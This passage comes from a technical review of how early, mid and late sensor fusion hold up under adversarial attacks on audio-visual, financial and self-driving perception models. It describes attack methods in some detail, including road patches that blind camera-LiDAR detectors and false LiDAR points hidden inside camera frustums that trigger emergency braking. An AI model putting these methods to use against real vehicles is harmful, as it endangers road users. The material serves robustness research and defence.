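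In a 2020 audio-visual study, Li and colleagues found the opposite, by a wide margin. They used AudioSet, a collection of two million ten-second YouTube clips labelled with 527 kinds of sound. They attacked the audio with a single universal perturbation, with an L₂ budget of 0.3, and left the video clean. The last column below shows each model's attacked score divided by its clean score.

| Design | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Share retained |
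|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 0.392 | 0.104 | 27% |
| Early (hybrid) | 0.41 | 0.07 | 17% |
| Mid, earlier join | 0.41 | 0.19 | 46% |
| Mid, later join | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48% |
| Late | 0.44 | 0.27 | 61% |

Under attack, the early model scored 0.07, lower than the audio-only model's 0.104, even though it also had clean video to draw on. Fusing at a later layer more than doubled the score under attack. But the "early" model is a hybrid, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model fuses two raw inputs.

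Yang, Lin and colleagues also found early fusion weaker in their supplementary sentiment test on film reviews. A transformer that fused video, audio and text early was 15.9% accurate with the audio attacked, 18.2% with the video attacked and 27.5% with the text attacked. The model they call late fusion, which is probably mid fusion, scored 56.9%, 51.2% and 39.1% under the same attacks.

Guessing would score 50%, so neither model was much use under attack. The early model, at 15.9%, did worse than guessing and was wrong about five times in six. Yang and colleagues don't report its clean accuracy, so the share it retained under attack is unknown.

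### Late fusion

Late fusion did best in the audio-visual study, but it also had the largest network because it ran complete audio and video models. The early-fusion design had the fewest parameters of the four. A bigger video model can help for reasons that have little to do with the fusion point. The late-fusion bound of Gong and colleagues rises with each sensor's margin, and a full-sized video classifier may well have larger margins than a cut-down one.

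Another result in the same study makes the fusion point look less decisive. Li and colleagues attacked several audio-only networks with the same budget. The score of a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that skip layers, fell from 0.352 to 0.214. That is 61% of its original score, the same share that late fusion kept, even though the ResNet had no clean video input. Late fusion still had the higher absolute score. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts may hide the gradients that the attack relies on, in which case the ResNet only looks robust.

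The strongest result for late fusion comes from a test with no separate sensors. Yang and colleagues treated individual frames of video clips from UCF-101, a standard dataset for recognising human actions, as if they were different sources. Their early-fusion model joined the frames into one input for a single network, while their late-fusion model processed each frame alone and averaged the outputs. The attacker changed only one frame.

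| Frames | Early: clean → attacked | Share retained | Late: clean → attacked | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% → 16.3% | 23% | 72.4% → 46.9% | 65% |
| 3 | 70.2% → 20.8% | 30% | 73.0% → 62.0% | 85% |
| 4 | 68.3% → 20.0% | 29% | 74.0% → 66.7% | 90% |
| 5 | 70.9% → 22.5% | 32% | 73.5% → 67.0% | 91% |

The gap is far too large to be chance. The late model also improved as frames were added, as expected, because the attacked frame's share of the average fell from a half to a fifth. The early model barely benefited from four clean frames instead of one.

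But frames from one clip are close to an ideal case for averaging because they show nearly the same thing, while a camera, a microphone and a motion sensor overlap much less. Any one frame is nearly enough to identify the action, since going from two frames to five raised the late model's clean accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Late fusion lost most of its protection when Yang and colleagues tested it on separate modalities. Their main experiments compared a mid-fusion model with a late-fusion model that averages the outputs of three separately trained networks. In one task, the models used colour frames, motion between frames and sound to recognise actions in EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view. The attacks used white-box PGD on one modality at a time. On clean data, the mid-fusion model named the right verb in 59.0% of clips and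 the late-fusion model in 56.8%. Under attack on any modality, both fell below 0.5%.

The late model failed because it averages raw class scores for this task, which lets one extreme score outweigh two correct ones. Averaging worked well on UCF-101, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they averaged raw scores or probabilities there.

Accuracies this close to zero can also obscure a difference between designs. Yang and colleagues counted how often the right verb was among the model's five highest-scoring answers. Both designs started at about 86%. Under attack, mid fusion fell to between 21% and 25%, and late fusion to between 48% and 64%. In the late model, the clean modalities apparently kept the right verb near the top even though the attack had put a wrong one first. This would matter to a system that uses the whole list of scores, but not to one that acts only on the top answer.

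Neither fusion point has a consistent advantage on the other two tasks. For cars in KITTI, average precision fell from about 93.5% to between 1.6% and 14.3% with mid fusion, and to between 3.1% and 12.6% with late fusion. On the film reviews, late fusion did slightly worse, scoring 52.6% against 56.9% when the attack changed the audio and 35.5% against 39.5% when it changed the text.

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) compares fusion points on financial data rather than sensor data, so there are no recordings from different devices to align. The task is to predict whether the Shanghai gold price will rise or fall the next day. Ma turns the same 15 trading days into two images: a chart of prices and trading volume, and a grid of 15 technical indicators. The early-fusion model stacks the two images as channels of one input. The other model gives each image its own encoder, joins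 the features and passes them through a single linear layer.

Ma calls the second design late fusion. It is formally mid fusion, but the layer after the join is linear, so it only adds up a score from each image, as in the model of Yang, Wei and colleagues.

The results use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every prediction is right, 0 when the model does no better than guessing, and −1 when every prediction is wrong. The table gives the scores for a small convolutional network under PGD with a budget of 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

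| Attacked image | Early | Separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Price chart | −0.104 | −0.029 |
| Indicators | −0.094 | 0.084 |
| Both | −0.317 | −0.072 |

Separate encoders did better in every row, but they kept useful predictions only when the attacker changed the indicators. When the attacker changed the chart, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Ma concludes that redundancy helps only against attacks on a single view. That conclusion is a little too strict, because the gap between the designs was widest when the attacker changed both images. At a quarter of the budget, the model with separate encoders scored 0.071 under the joint attack, while the early-fusion model scored −0.014.

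These effects are small, and the task is hard. The models did no better than chance on the full set, so Ma kept only days on which the price moved by at least 0.6%, which left 279 test days. Clean scores varied between training runs by about as much as they differed between the two designs. The network mattered more than the fusion point. When the larger ResNet-18 replaced the small network, the separate-encoder model scored −1.000 under the same attack on the indicators, which means it got every day wrong.

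*TRIDENT* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector that combines audio, video and radio signals, provides further but weaker evidence for late fusion. Under heavy noise, its audio-visual models with gated fusion generally did worse than those with late fusion. However, the best late-fusion pairing it highlights was still only 66.8% accurate, and the test used noise, not adversarial attacks.

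### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when each model's fusion point is labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues never tested late fusion, so their results don't conflict with any finding that late fusion is best. The table lists the comparisons using this report's definitions.

| Comparison | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, driving | Camera or LiDAR | Early ahead of mid for full-image attacks, otherwise nearly level |
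| Li and colleagues, sound events | Audio only | Late ahead of mid, mid far ahead of early (hybrid) |
| Yang and colleagues, film reviews | Any one of three modalities | Probable mid far ahead of early |
| Yang and colleagues, video frames | One frame | Late far ahead of early |
| Yang and colleagues, three main tasks | Any one of three modalities | Mid and late similar on the top answer |
| Ma, gold prices | One image or both | Separate encoders ahead of early |

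The remaining disagreement is over whether early or mid fusion holds up better. Wang and colleagues found early fusion equal to or better than mid fusion, while the other three groups found it clearly worse.

Model size alone can't explain this. It could account for the audio-visual result, where models that fused later had more parameters, and for the gold-price result, where separate encoders meant two networks instead of one. But Wang and colleagues' mid-fusion detector had two full feature extractors, while their early-fusion detector had one, and the extra capacity did not make it more robust.

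The choice of units affects only comparisons between sensors. When two fusion designs face the same attack on the same sensor, the attack budget is the same for both, so the units don't affect the comparison.

An attack with that budget can show a difference between the designs only if, in practice, it is strong enough to harm at least one of them but not so strong that both fail completely, as they did on EPIC-Kitchens. The LiDAR attacks of Wang and colleagues may have been too weak, because they moved individual points and converting the points to a depth map smoothed out part of the change. Wang and colleagues also attacked AVOD, another camera-LiDAR detector, which was much more vulnerable through the LiDAR. AVOD uses a map of the ground seen from above, which preserves every shift of a point. The near-tie under LiDAR attacks is therefore weak evidence that the fusion point makes no difference.

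The attacks may also have missed the worst perturbation. One common check is to compute perturbations on a different model and transfer them. If these do more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box search has failed. Yang and colleagues' EPIC-Kitchens results mostly pass this check. Transferred attacks left the standard models at most a few percent accurate but generally did no more damage than direct ones. Wang and colleagues' camera attacks also pass. Their transferred LiDAR attacks were about as ineffective as the direct ones, as expected if the depth map was weakening both.

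The other two studies used limited searches for perturbations. Ma's PGD starts from the clean image and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel reaches the edge of its budget only if all ten steps push it in the same direction. Li and colleagues applied the same perturbation to every clip, which does less damage than fitting one to each clip. A stronger attack would lower the scores in both studies, perhaps by different amounts for different fusion points. In the audio-visual study, it could even widen late fusion's lead, because the best attack on an early or mid-fusion model can depend on what the video shows, which a universal perturbation can't do.

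Another possible cause is that the studies attacked sensors that their models relied on to different degrees. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter even when the fusion point stays the same. Its mid-fusion model was 86.5% accurate on Kinetics-Sounds. PGD attacks on the audio lowered that to 85.6%, while attacks on the video lowered it to 6.6%. On AudioSet, attacking either modality hurt the same kind of model by a similar amount. Its score fell from 0.427 to 0.310 when the audio was attacked and to 0.339 when the video was attacked.

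The dataset doesn't determine which sensor is dominant either. Yang, Wei and colleagues also used Kinetics-Sounds, and audio was the weak point in their model. The two groups used different networks and budgets. Testing only audio would have made one model look robust and the other fragile.

This is a serious limitation of the 2020 audio-visual comparison, which attacked only the audio. Its late-fusion model had a complete video network and may have relied less on sound, so an attack on the video could have produced a different ranking. Reliance on the attacked input doesn't explain the driving result, however. Wang and colleagues' early-fusion model seems to have made little use of the LiDAR and so must have relied heavily on the camera, yet it was the more robust of the two when the attack covered the whole image.

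Input alignment could also explain why early fusion did relatively well in the driving study, though none of these experiments isolates its effect. Wang and colleagues projected the depth map onto the camera image, so each pixel's colour and depth described the same spot in the street. A first layer that mixes them can learn, for instance, that the edge of a car usually appears in both. The inputs to the other early-fusion models had no such correspondence. The audio-visual model attached video features to a spectrogram, and Ma stacked two images in which the same height has unrelated meanings. Early fusion may be a reasonable choice only for inputs that align point by point.

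The other difference is pretraining. Separate encoders can each start from a network already trained on their type of data, whereas early fusion usually needs a modified first layer. Li and colleagues used a video encoder pretrained on a large video collection. Ma's ResNet-18 started from weights trained on photographs, and with early fusion it scored only 0.018 on clean data, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues removed mid fusion's advantage by training from scratch on Waymo. For KITTI, they started each model from its own Waymo weights, so neither design had a better-matched starting point there either. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Ma's small network wasn't pretrained and early fusion still did worse.

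To determine which fusion point holds up best, researchers would have to train early, mid and late fusion models with similar numbers of parameters and the same pretraining, then attack each sensor in turn over a range of attack budgets.

### Removing the attacked sensor

Comparisons between fusion points show only their relative robustness. To judge whether any of them is good, it is useful to compare them with an unattacked model built without the attacked sensor. If a camera-LiDAR detector under a camera attack performs worse than a LiDAR-only detector, adding the camera has made detection worse under that attack.

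The baseline also makes different sensors easier to compare, because it shows how much each one contributes. If an attack on a sensor lowers performance by 20 points and removing that sensor would lower it by 19, the attack has done little more than cancel the sensor's contribution. But if removing the sensor would lower performance by only one point, the attack has also made the model ignore or override good evidence from the other sensors.

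Yang and colleagues trained such models for their main tasks, leaving out one modality at a time. The table compares these models with the attacked three-modality models. The figures are percentages, giving accuracy for verbs and reviews and average precision for cars.

| Task and attacked modality | Mid, attacked | Late, attacked | Modality removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking verbs, colour frames | 0.1 | 0.3 | 55.8 |
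| Cooking verbs, motion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Cooking verbs, sound | 0.1 | 0.4 | 53.9 |
| Cars, camera | 14.3 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| Cars, LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6 | 3.1 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews, audio | 56.9 | 52.6 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews, text | 39.5 | 35.5 | 69.8 |

The differences between mid and late fusion look trivial compared with the last column. For cars, any two of the three modalities were nearly as good as all three, so the models had almost complete redundancy, but standard training did not teach them to use it when one modality went wrong.

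Several of the other experiments allow the same comparison, and in each, the fused model with one input attacked did worse than a clean model without that input. Late fusion did well on video frames, but it was 67.0% accurate with one of five frames attacked and 74.0% accurate with four clean frames. In Ma's study, a small network that used only the price chart scored 0.109, while the separate-encoder model scored 0.084 with the indicators attacked. A model that used only the indicators scored 0.079, while the same separate-encoder model scored −0.029 with the chart attacked. On AudioSet, the mid-fusion model of Li, Qu and colleagues scored 0.339 with the video attacked, while a clean model with no video scored 0.383.

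For the Waymo detectors, the scores to beat are 0.238 under a camera attack and 0.322 under a LiDAR attack. Wang and colleagues say all the models performed very badly when an attacker could make large changes to the whole image. Early fusion's advantage is therefore most useful when the changes are smaller and the camera may still contribute something.

A fused model can score higher than a model without the attacked modality when the attack is weak, even though Yang and colleagues call the latter an upper bound. At a quarter of Ma's full attack budget, the separate-encoder model scored 0.113 with the indicators attacked, slightly above the 0.109 for the chart alone. That difference is too small to be conclusive given the variation between runs, but a lightly disturbed sensor can still carry useful information that would be lost by removing it.

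Removing a sensor also requires knowing which one is under attack. The baseline has that knowledge built in, and a deployed model doesn't.

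## Can attacking one sensor defeat a driving model?

In most published tests, changing the data from just one sensor is enough to make a fused driving model fail. In the newest study, from 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a driving dataset from cars with six cameras, LiDAR and radar. They altered either the front camera's images or the radar points, never both.

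Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, so a higher mAP is better. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to each part of the view, so a lower average error is better. Four of the five use mid fusion. Zhou and colleagues class the fifth, DORN, as late fusion, but this report counts it as mid fusion because it combines features rather than predictions.

Under the weakest vertical motion blur, RADIANT's mAP fell from 0.363 to 0.290 and Cam&mmWave's error rose from 2.037 to 7.156. Radar changes had much less effect. Even when every radar distance was wrong by 200%, Cam&mmWave's error rose only to 2.307. The table gives each change relative to the model's clean score, because these scores differ between the camera and radar detection tests (CRN's was 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other).

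| Model | Measure | Weakest vertical blur | Strongest vertical blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN | mAP | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (better of two sets of camera results) | Error | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Error | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN | Error | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

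The weakest blur raised the error of one depth model, Cam&mmWave, by 251%. Zhou and colleagues report this figure for depth models in general, but the other two did considerably better. Cam&mmWave merges its features through a gate that could have reduced the camera's weight as the image got worse. The gate evidently didn't reduce it enough, perhaps because its training had not prepared it for such images.

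Under most of the strongest distortions, the detectors' scores fell to about 75% of their clean values, with RADIANT near 0.27 and CRN near 0.35, whatever the type of blur. This is probably because the distortions affected only the front camera, so the other five cameras still supplied their share of the objects. If so, detection in the front view had almost completely failed, and the 25% drop understates the damage.

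Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between the sensors to how the models use them. A camera image covers the whole view in detail, while radar returns scattered points, so the models depend mostly on camera features. The detectors commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The depth models use a radar point only if they can match it to part of the image with enough confidence. The models give the remaining points a learned weight, and some can fall back on the camera when the radar looks unreliable, but none of them filters the camera data in a comparable way.

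This explanation fits the results, but it makes the detectors' resistance to radar attacks less impressive. They lost only 3% of their score when 70% of the radar points disappeared, so they may resist bad radar data largely because radar contributes little to their performance.

Because the distortions were fixed and not optimised, a deliberate attack on the camera could do more damage with less visible changes. Heavy blur also destroys information, so any model that relies on the camera would suffer some of this damage. The radar attacks may have had little effect because they were weak. Adding 10% more false points even raised both detectors' scores slightly, for example from 0.380 to 0.386 for RADIANT. False points that match the camera image would be harder to filter out, as later experiments with LiDAR show.

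The study can't show whether the fusion point matters. Zhou and colleagues left out early-fusion models because the existing ones were not open source, and none of the five models combines finished predictions, not even DORN.

### Attacking through the less important sensor

Camera-LiDAR models are a good test of whether an attacker has to target the sensor a model depends on most, as the camera-radar results might suggest. LiDAR usually contributes more than the camera to 3D detection. On nuScenes, BEVFusion-PKU scores 0.679 mAP with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with the camera alone. Cheng and colleagues randomly scrambled part of one sensor's data and found that scrambling LiDAR points harmed fusion models' performance much more than scrambling pixels did.

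They then used white-box attacks on the camera input alone to try to stop six camera-LiDAR models from detecting objects, and succeeded against all six.

The attack starts by finding which parts of an image are worth changing. Testing a patch at every position would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues let an optimiser choose the positions and the replacement pixels together. Let x be the camera image, p a replacement image and M a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The altered image is

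x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

Where M is 0, the original pixel remains, and where M is 1, the replacement takes over. The optimiser adjusts p and M to

minimise (mean squared detection score) + λ · (mean squared mask value)

The LiDAR data stay clean throughout. The first term favors changes that make the model less confident about the objects in the scene. The second penalizes every pixel that the mask changes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty rises with the mask value, so each part of the mask settles where the penalty for a further increase would outweigh the resulting drop in confidence. High values remain only where changes to the image do the most damage, so the finished mask is a map of the model's sensitivity.

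Heatmaps that show which pixels a model's decision depends on would normally highlight the cars and pedestrians. The mask can also show that changing an empty stretch of road would stop a model from detecting a pedestrian beside it.

Cheng and colleagues call a model object-sensitive if its average mask value on objects is more than three times its average on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. For example, averages of 0.6 on objects and 0.1 on the background would make a model object-sensitive, while 0.6 and 0.4 would make it globally sensitive. The threshold of three is a judgment call, but the two groups behaved very differently when attacked.

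For the main test, the researchers simulated a 2 by 2.5 metre printed patch on the road, seven metres ahead of a stationary car. They computed the patch from the first half of a recorded scene and tested it on the second half, in which different road users could appear. In a separate test, they put a patch of one square metre on the back of a vehicle ahead and measured the model's confidence in detecting that vehicle. The table shows the results of both tests, along with those for BEVFormer, a camera-only model.

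| Model | Sensitivity | Patch on road: mAP | Patch on vehicle: its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Global | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Global | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | Object | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | Object | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | Object | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | Object | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
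| BEVFormer (cameras only) | Object | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The patch on the road hurt only the two globally sensitive models, BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT. BEVFusion-PKU lost more, and its fall from 0.824 to 0.353 is Cheng and colleagues' headline result. Its average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242.

The patch on the vehicle worked against every model. Across the six fusion models, the target's mean score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues require for a valid detection. Detection of other objects was almost unchanged. Having clean LiDAR data made almost no difference for TransFusion, whose score for the target fell by 89%, compared with 90% for the camera-only model.

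An attacked sensor can also hurt performance much more than a missing one. BEVFusion-PKU keeps 96% of its full-dataset score when it uses LiDAR alone, but with the patch on the road, it keeps only 43% of its score on the test scene. The two percentages come from different test data, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The practical threat is narrower than it appears from the table, because the road patch is made for a particular model and place and its effect depends on distance. In a further test with a larger patch, mAP fell by 59–71% when the patch was between 7 and 9 metres away, but by 9% at 9.5 metres and less than 1% at 10 metres.

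Cheng and colleagues also printed a patch, photographed it with a phone on a closed road and substituted the photographs for 30 front-camera images in the dataset. The mean score of three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217, which shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed. However, the LiDAR data came from the original recording, so the experiment doesn't show what a complete sensor system would have recorded. They also didn't test a moving car.

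### Which designs are sensitive across the whole image?

The six models differ in many ways, but the network that processes the images best separates the two types. BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT use a Swin Transformer, in which self-attention combines information from distant parts of the image. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use a ResNet, a convolutional network whose small filters each cover only a few neighbouring pixels. PointAugmenting and the camera-only BEVFormer also use convolutional networks.

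This pattern alone would be weak evidence, because the two BEVFusion models also share a fusion method that could have caused it. Both place camera and LiDAR features on one map of the ground. To separate the explanations, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet and kept the rest of the design. The sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects, so the image network has a large influence even when the fusion method stays the same.

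The likely mechanism is self-attention, which lets a patch on the road change the features of a pedestrian several metres away before the camera and LiDAR data are fused. This happens less in a ResNet because information spreads only gradually, layer by layer, so Cheng and colleagues recommend using one. A ResNet would reduce the area an attacker can use, but a patch on the object itself would still work, as the last column of the table shows.

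Five of the six models use mid fusion, and they include both globally sensitive and object-sensitive models, so the fusion stage doesn't separate the two types. The sixth, PointAugmenting, is a hybrid that attaches image features to LiDAR points, and it behaved like the object-sensitive mid-fusion models. None of the six uses late fusion. Cheng and colleagues expect the success of their attack on a late-fusion model to depend on how much weight the model gives the camera.

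### Reliance and vulnerability are different

Earlier work had found that a model can almost always rely on one sensor and still fail when an attacker changes the other. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* covers attacks on AVOD, a mid-fusion detector that combines a camera image with a LiDAR map of the ground. To find out which sensor AVOD relied on, the researchers took 600 scenes and paired the image from each with the LiDAR data from every other. In 91% of cases, AVOD placed its boxes where the LiDAR data had them. The detectors of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have depended more on the camera.

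Yet changing only the image made AVOD miss 94.17% of the vehicles and 97.11% of the pedestrians and cyclists it had previously detected. The same group also made AVOD report nonexistent vehicles, with a success rate of 89.1%. They considered only places where the LiDAR had recorded some points, which ruled out the easiest defence.

These findings are compatible because an image from another scene is still an ordinary image. Suppose a model's score for a car is 0.9 times the LiDAR evidence plus 0.1 times the camera evidence, and that ordinary evidence ranges from −1 to +1. If the LiDAR evidence is +1, the worst ordinary image lowers the score only to 0.8. An optimised image can push the camera evidence outside that range. If the camera evidence reaches −10, the score falls to −0.1 and the model misses the car. The small weight on the camera therefore protects the model against images from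 the wrong scene, but not against images optimised to produce extreme features.

The same distinction explains Cheng and colleagues' results. Randomly scrambling pixels showed that the models normally relied little on the camera, while the patches measured how far the camera could move the result in the worst case.

AVOD's greater reliance on LiDAR did make some attacks harder. Adding a false vehicle took more than four times as much distortion per pixel as removing a real one, presumably because the image had to supply evidence that the LiDAR data lacked. The attack behind the 94.17% figure was designed to keep distortion small but had no fixed limit, so the result doesn't show how AVOD would perform against an attacker with a strict one.

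The researchers then computed a single patch to use on any vehicle, which is harder than fitting the changes to each image. It hid 64.03% of the vehicles, while patches of random noise in the same positions hid none. The effect therefore came from the patch's pattern, not from covering part of the car.

When a model uses its sensors more equally, either one can be a serious weakness. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked MFNet, which assigns each pixel in a city street scene to one of nine classes, such as car, person or background. MFNet encodes colour and thermal images separately before merging their features, so it is mid fusion. The researchers measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. The table shows how much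 of the clean score remained under PGD, with budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Attacked image | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 52.8% | 36.9% | 28.6% |
| Thermal | 55.2% | 40.6% | 33.2% |

Attacks on the two sensors did similar damage. The attack budgets aren't quite comparable, although they look equal, because a colour image has three values per pixel and a thermal image has one.

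Even the figures of around 30% overstate the performance that remained. Under the largest attack on the colour images, MFNet's mean accuracy across the nine classes was 0.117. A model that labelled every pixel as background would score one ninth, or 0.111, because it would get all of the background right and nothing else. MFNet had lost nearly all ability to identify anything on the street, although the attack did not alter its thermal images.

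At the smallest budget, the model kept 41.9% of its clean score under FGSM on the colour images and 52.8% under PGD. A proper PGD search should do at least as much damage as a single FGSM step, so this search was probably too weak and the table understates the possible damage at that budget. Yu and colleagues state that the fused model was as vulnerable as a single-sensor one, but their tables cover only the fused model.

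### False LiDAR points that agree with the camera

The attacks described so far make one sensor's data conflict with the other's. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that avoids this conflict by adding false LiDAR points consistent with the camera image. The attacker does not change the image and knows nothing about the model.

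It takes advantage of what a single image can't directly measure. Suppose a point lies X metres to the side of a camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead. Its position in the image is

(u, v) = (f · X/Z, f · Y/Z)

where f is the camera's focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z together changes neither u nor v, so all the points on a straight line out from the camera appear at the same pixel. If a detector draws a box around a car in the image, the box fixes the car's direction but not its distance. In three dimensions, the box corresponds to a widening pyramid that starts at the camera. The researchers call this region a frustum, which strictly means a pyramid with its tip cut off.

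Suppose a real car is 2 metres wide and 20 metres away. At 30 metres, the frustum is 3 metres wide, so a 2-metre-wide cluster of false LiDAR points fits inside it. Projected onto the camera image, the cluster falls within the real car's box, so the image appears to confirm a car at the false location. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is.

Whether false LiDAR points fooled a model depended heavily on where they were placed. Hallyburton and colleagues first placed them without accounting for the camera. These points often fooled LiDAR-only models when they were close to the car. Fusion with a camera protected three of the four fusion models tested, against which generally fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. The fourth, EPNet, was the exception, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

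The researchers then placed the points inside frustums, trying many combinations of point count, up to 200, and distance, from 10 metres in front of the real car to 30 metres behind it. They counted a car as attackable if at least one combination produced a false object. The table gives the results for each design. Two of the models use a cascade, in which a camera detector draws a box and a second network looks for the object among the LiDAR points in the corresponding frustum. A cascade is a hybrid because it combines a finished prediction from the camera with raw points from the LiDAR.

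| Design | Model | Points that ignore the camera | Points in the frustum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (hybrid) | Frustum PointNet | Generally under 5% success | Nearly all cars attackable at 15–60 m |
| Cascade (hybrid) | Frustum ConvNet | Generally under 5% success | Nearly all at 15–40 m, fewer at 40–60 m |
| Mid fusion | AVOD | Generally under 5% success | Nearly all at 15–60 m |
| Mid fusion | EPNet | Vulnerable | Nearly all at 15–60 m |
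| Late fusion | Baidu Apollo | No result | False object and emergency braking in one simulated scene |

The last two columns measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The lower figure, 5%, is the success rate of individual attempts, while the higher one, nearly 100%, is the share of cars for which at least one of many attempts worked. An attacker who has one chance and can't see the model's output would succeed less often. Still, the attack needed few points. For nearly all the models, the smallest successful cluster averaged fewer than 20.

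Cascades are especially easy to mislead because the camera box determines which LiDAR points the second network processes. Frustum PointNet also allows only one object per frustum, so a false detection replaces the real one. In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 genuine LiDAR points. After the researchers added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, the model detected a car at the false position and missed the real one. A cascade is also directly exposed to attacks on the camera, because the second network can't detect an object that the image detector has missed.

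The attack also worked against mid fusion, where the model has the full features of both sensors and could have detected the problem. A car's apparent size in the image gives some evidence of its distance. A box that fits a 2-metre-wide car at 20 metres would fit a car at 30 metres only if that car were 3 metres wide, which is wider than any ordinary car. A model that compared apparent size with LiDAR distance could reject a large displacement, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in car size. The results suggest that AVOD and EPNet made little effective use of apparent size.

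The evidence for late fusion is a single demonstration. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, detects objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data and combines the results in its tracking software. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded a scene in a simulator, added false points in front of a real car and ran Apollo on the altered recording. The camera detector still detected the real car, but the LiDAR detector reported a new object nearby, and Apollo braked hard. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight Apollo gives LiDAR. A late-fusion system with different weights might have ignored the false object, but it could also ignore a real obstacle that only the LiDAR detected.

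One false detection doesn't usually change how a car drives, because tracking software predicts where each object should be next and ignores detections too far from the prediction. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore moved the false points gradually, and passed Frustum PointNet's detections to a standard tracker of this kind. In a scene at an intersection, they added ten clusters of false points over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made the car in front appear to accelerate away, which could cause an adaptive cruise control system to speed up towards it.

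These driving results come from recorded or simulated data. With real hardware, Hallyburton and colleagues controlled how far away false points appeared in line with a target car, but the laser and the LiDAR under attack were both stationary. To attack a moving vehicle, an attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at the vehicle's LiDAR, which the team had not demonstrated.

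## What if the attacker reaches several sensors?

Redundant sensors protect a car best when they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each miss an obstacle in 1 frame in 100. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss it in only 1 frame in 10,000. If the misses share a cause, both could miss it in as many as 1 frame in 100. An attacker who reaches both sensors can make the detectors fail together and make each one fail far more often.

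An object's shape can affect both sensors, because it determines where the LiDAR pulses land and what outline and shading the camera records. Colour mainly affects the camera, so a sticker can transform the image while leaving the positions of the LiDAR points almost unchanged. The frustum attack left the image unaltered and placed false LiDAR points where they agreed with it. An attacker who reshapes a real object changes both sensors' data, and the two agree automatically because they come from the same object.

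### One object, two sets of data

The general joint attack gives each sensor its own perturbation, δ₁ and δ₂, which the attacker chooses separately. With a physical object, the attacker chooses only the object. Let S be its normal shape and S′ the altered one. Let R₁(S′) be the image a camera would record with the altered object in the scene, and R₂(S′) the corresponding point cloud. In simplified form, the attack formulated by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, is to

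minimise, on average over t, C(f(R₁(tS′), R₂(tS′))) + λ · (surface penalty), subject to ‖S′ − S‖∞ ≤ ε

Here C is the model's confidence that the object is there. Each t shifts or turns the object slightly, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact viewpoint. The surface penalty discourages shapes that are too rough to manufacture or that extend below the road, and λ sets its weight. The budget ε is now the maximum distance any point on the surface may move along each axis.

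The changes have to be physically consistent. If a corner of the object moves two centimetres to the left, both sensors must record it there, each from its own position on the car. Perturbations chosen separately for each sensor can pair an image of one shape with a point cloud of another, which no real object could produce. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism of the earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues.

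Consistency restricts the attacker because it rules out many combinations of δ₁ and δ₂. Results from a digital joint attack can therefore overstate what a real object could do. But a consistent attack is also harder to detect, because a defence that looks for contradictions between the sensors finds fewer.

### Fooling two separate detectors

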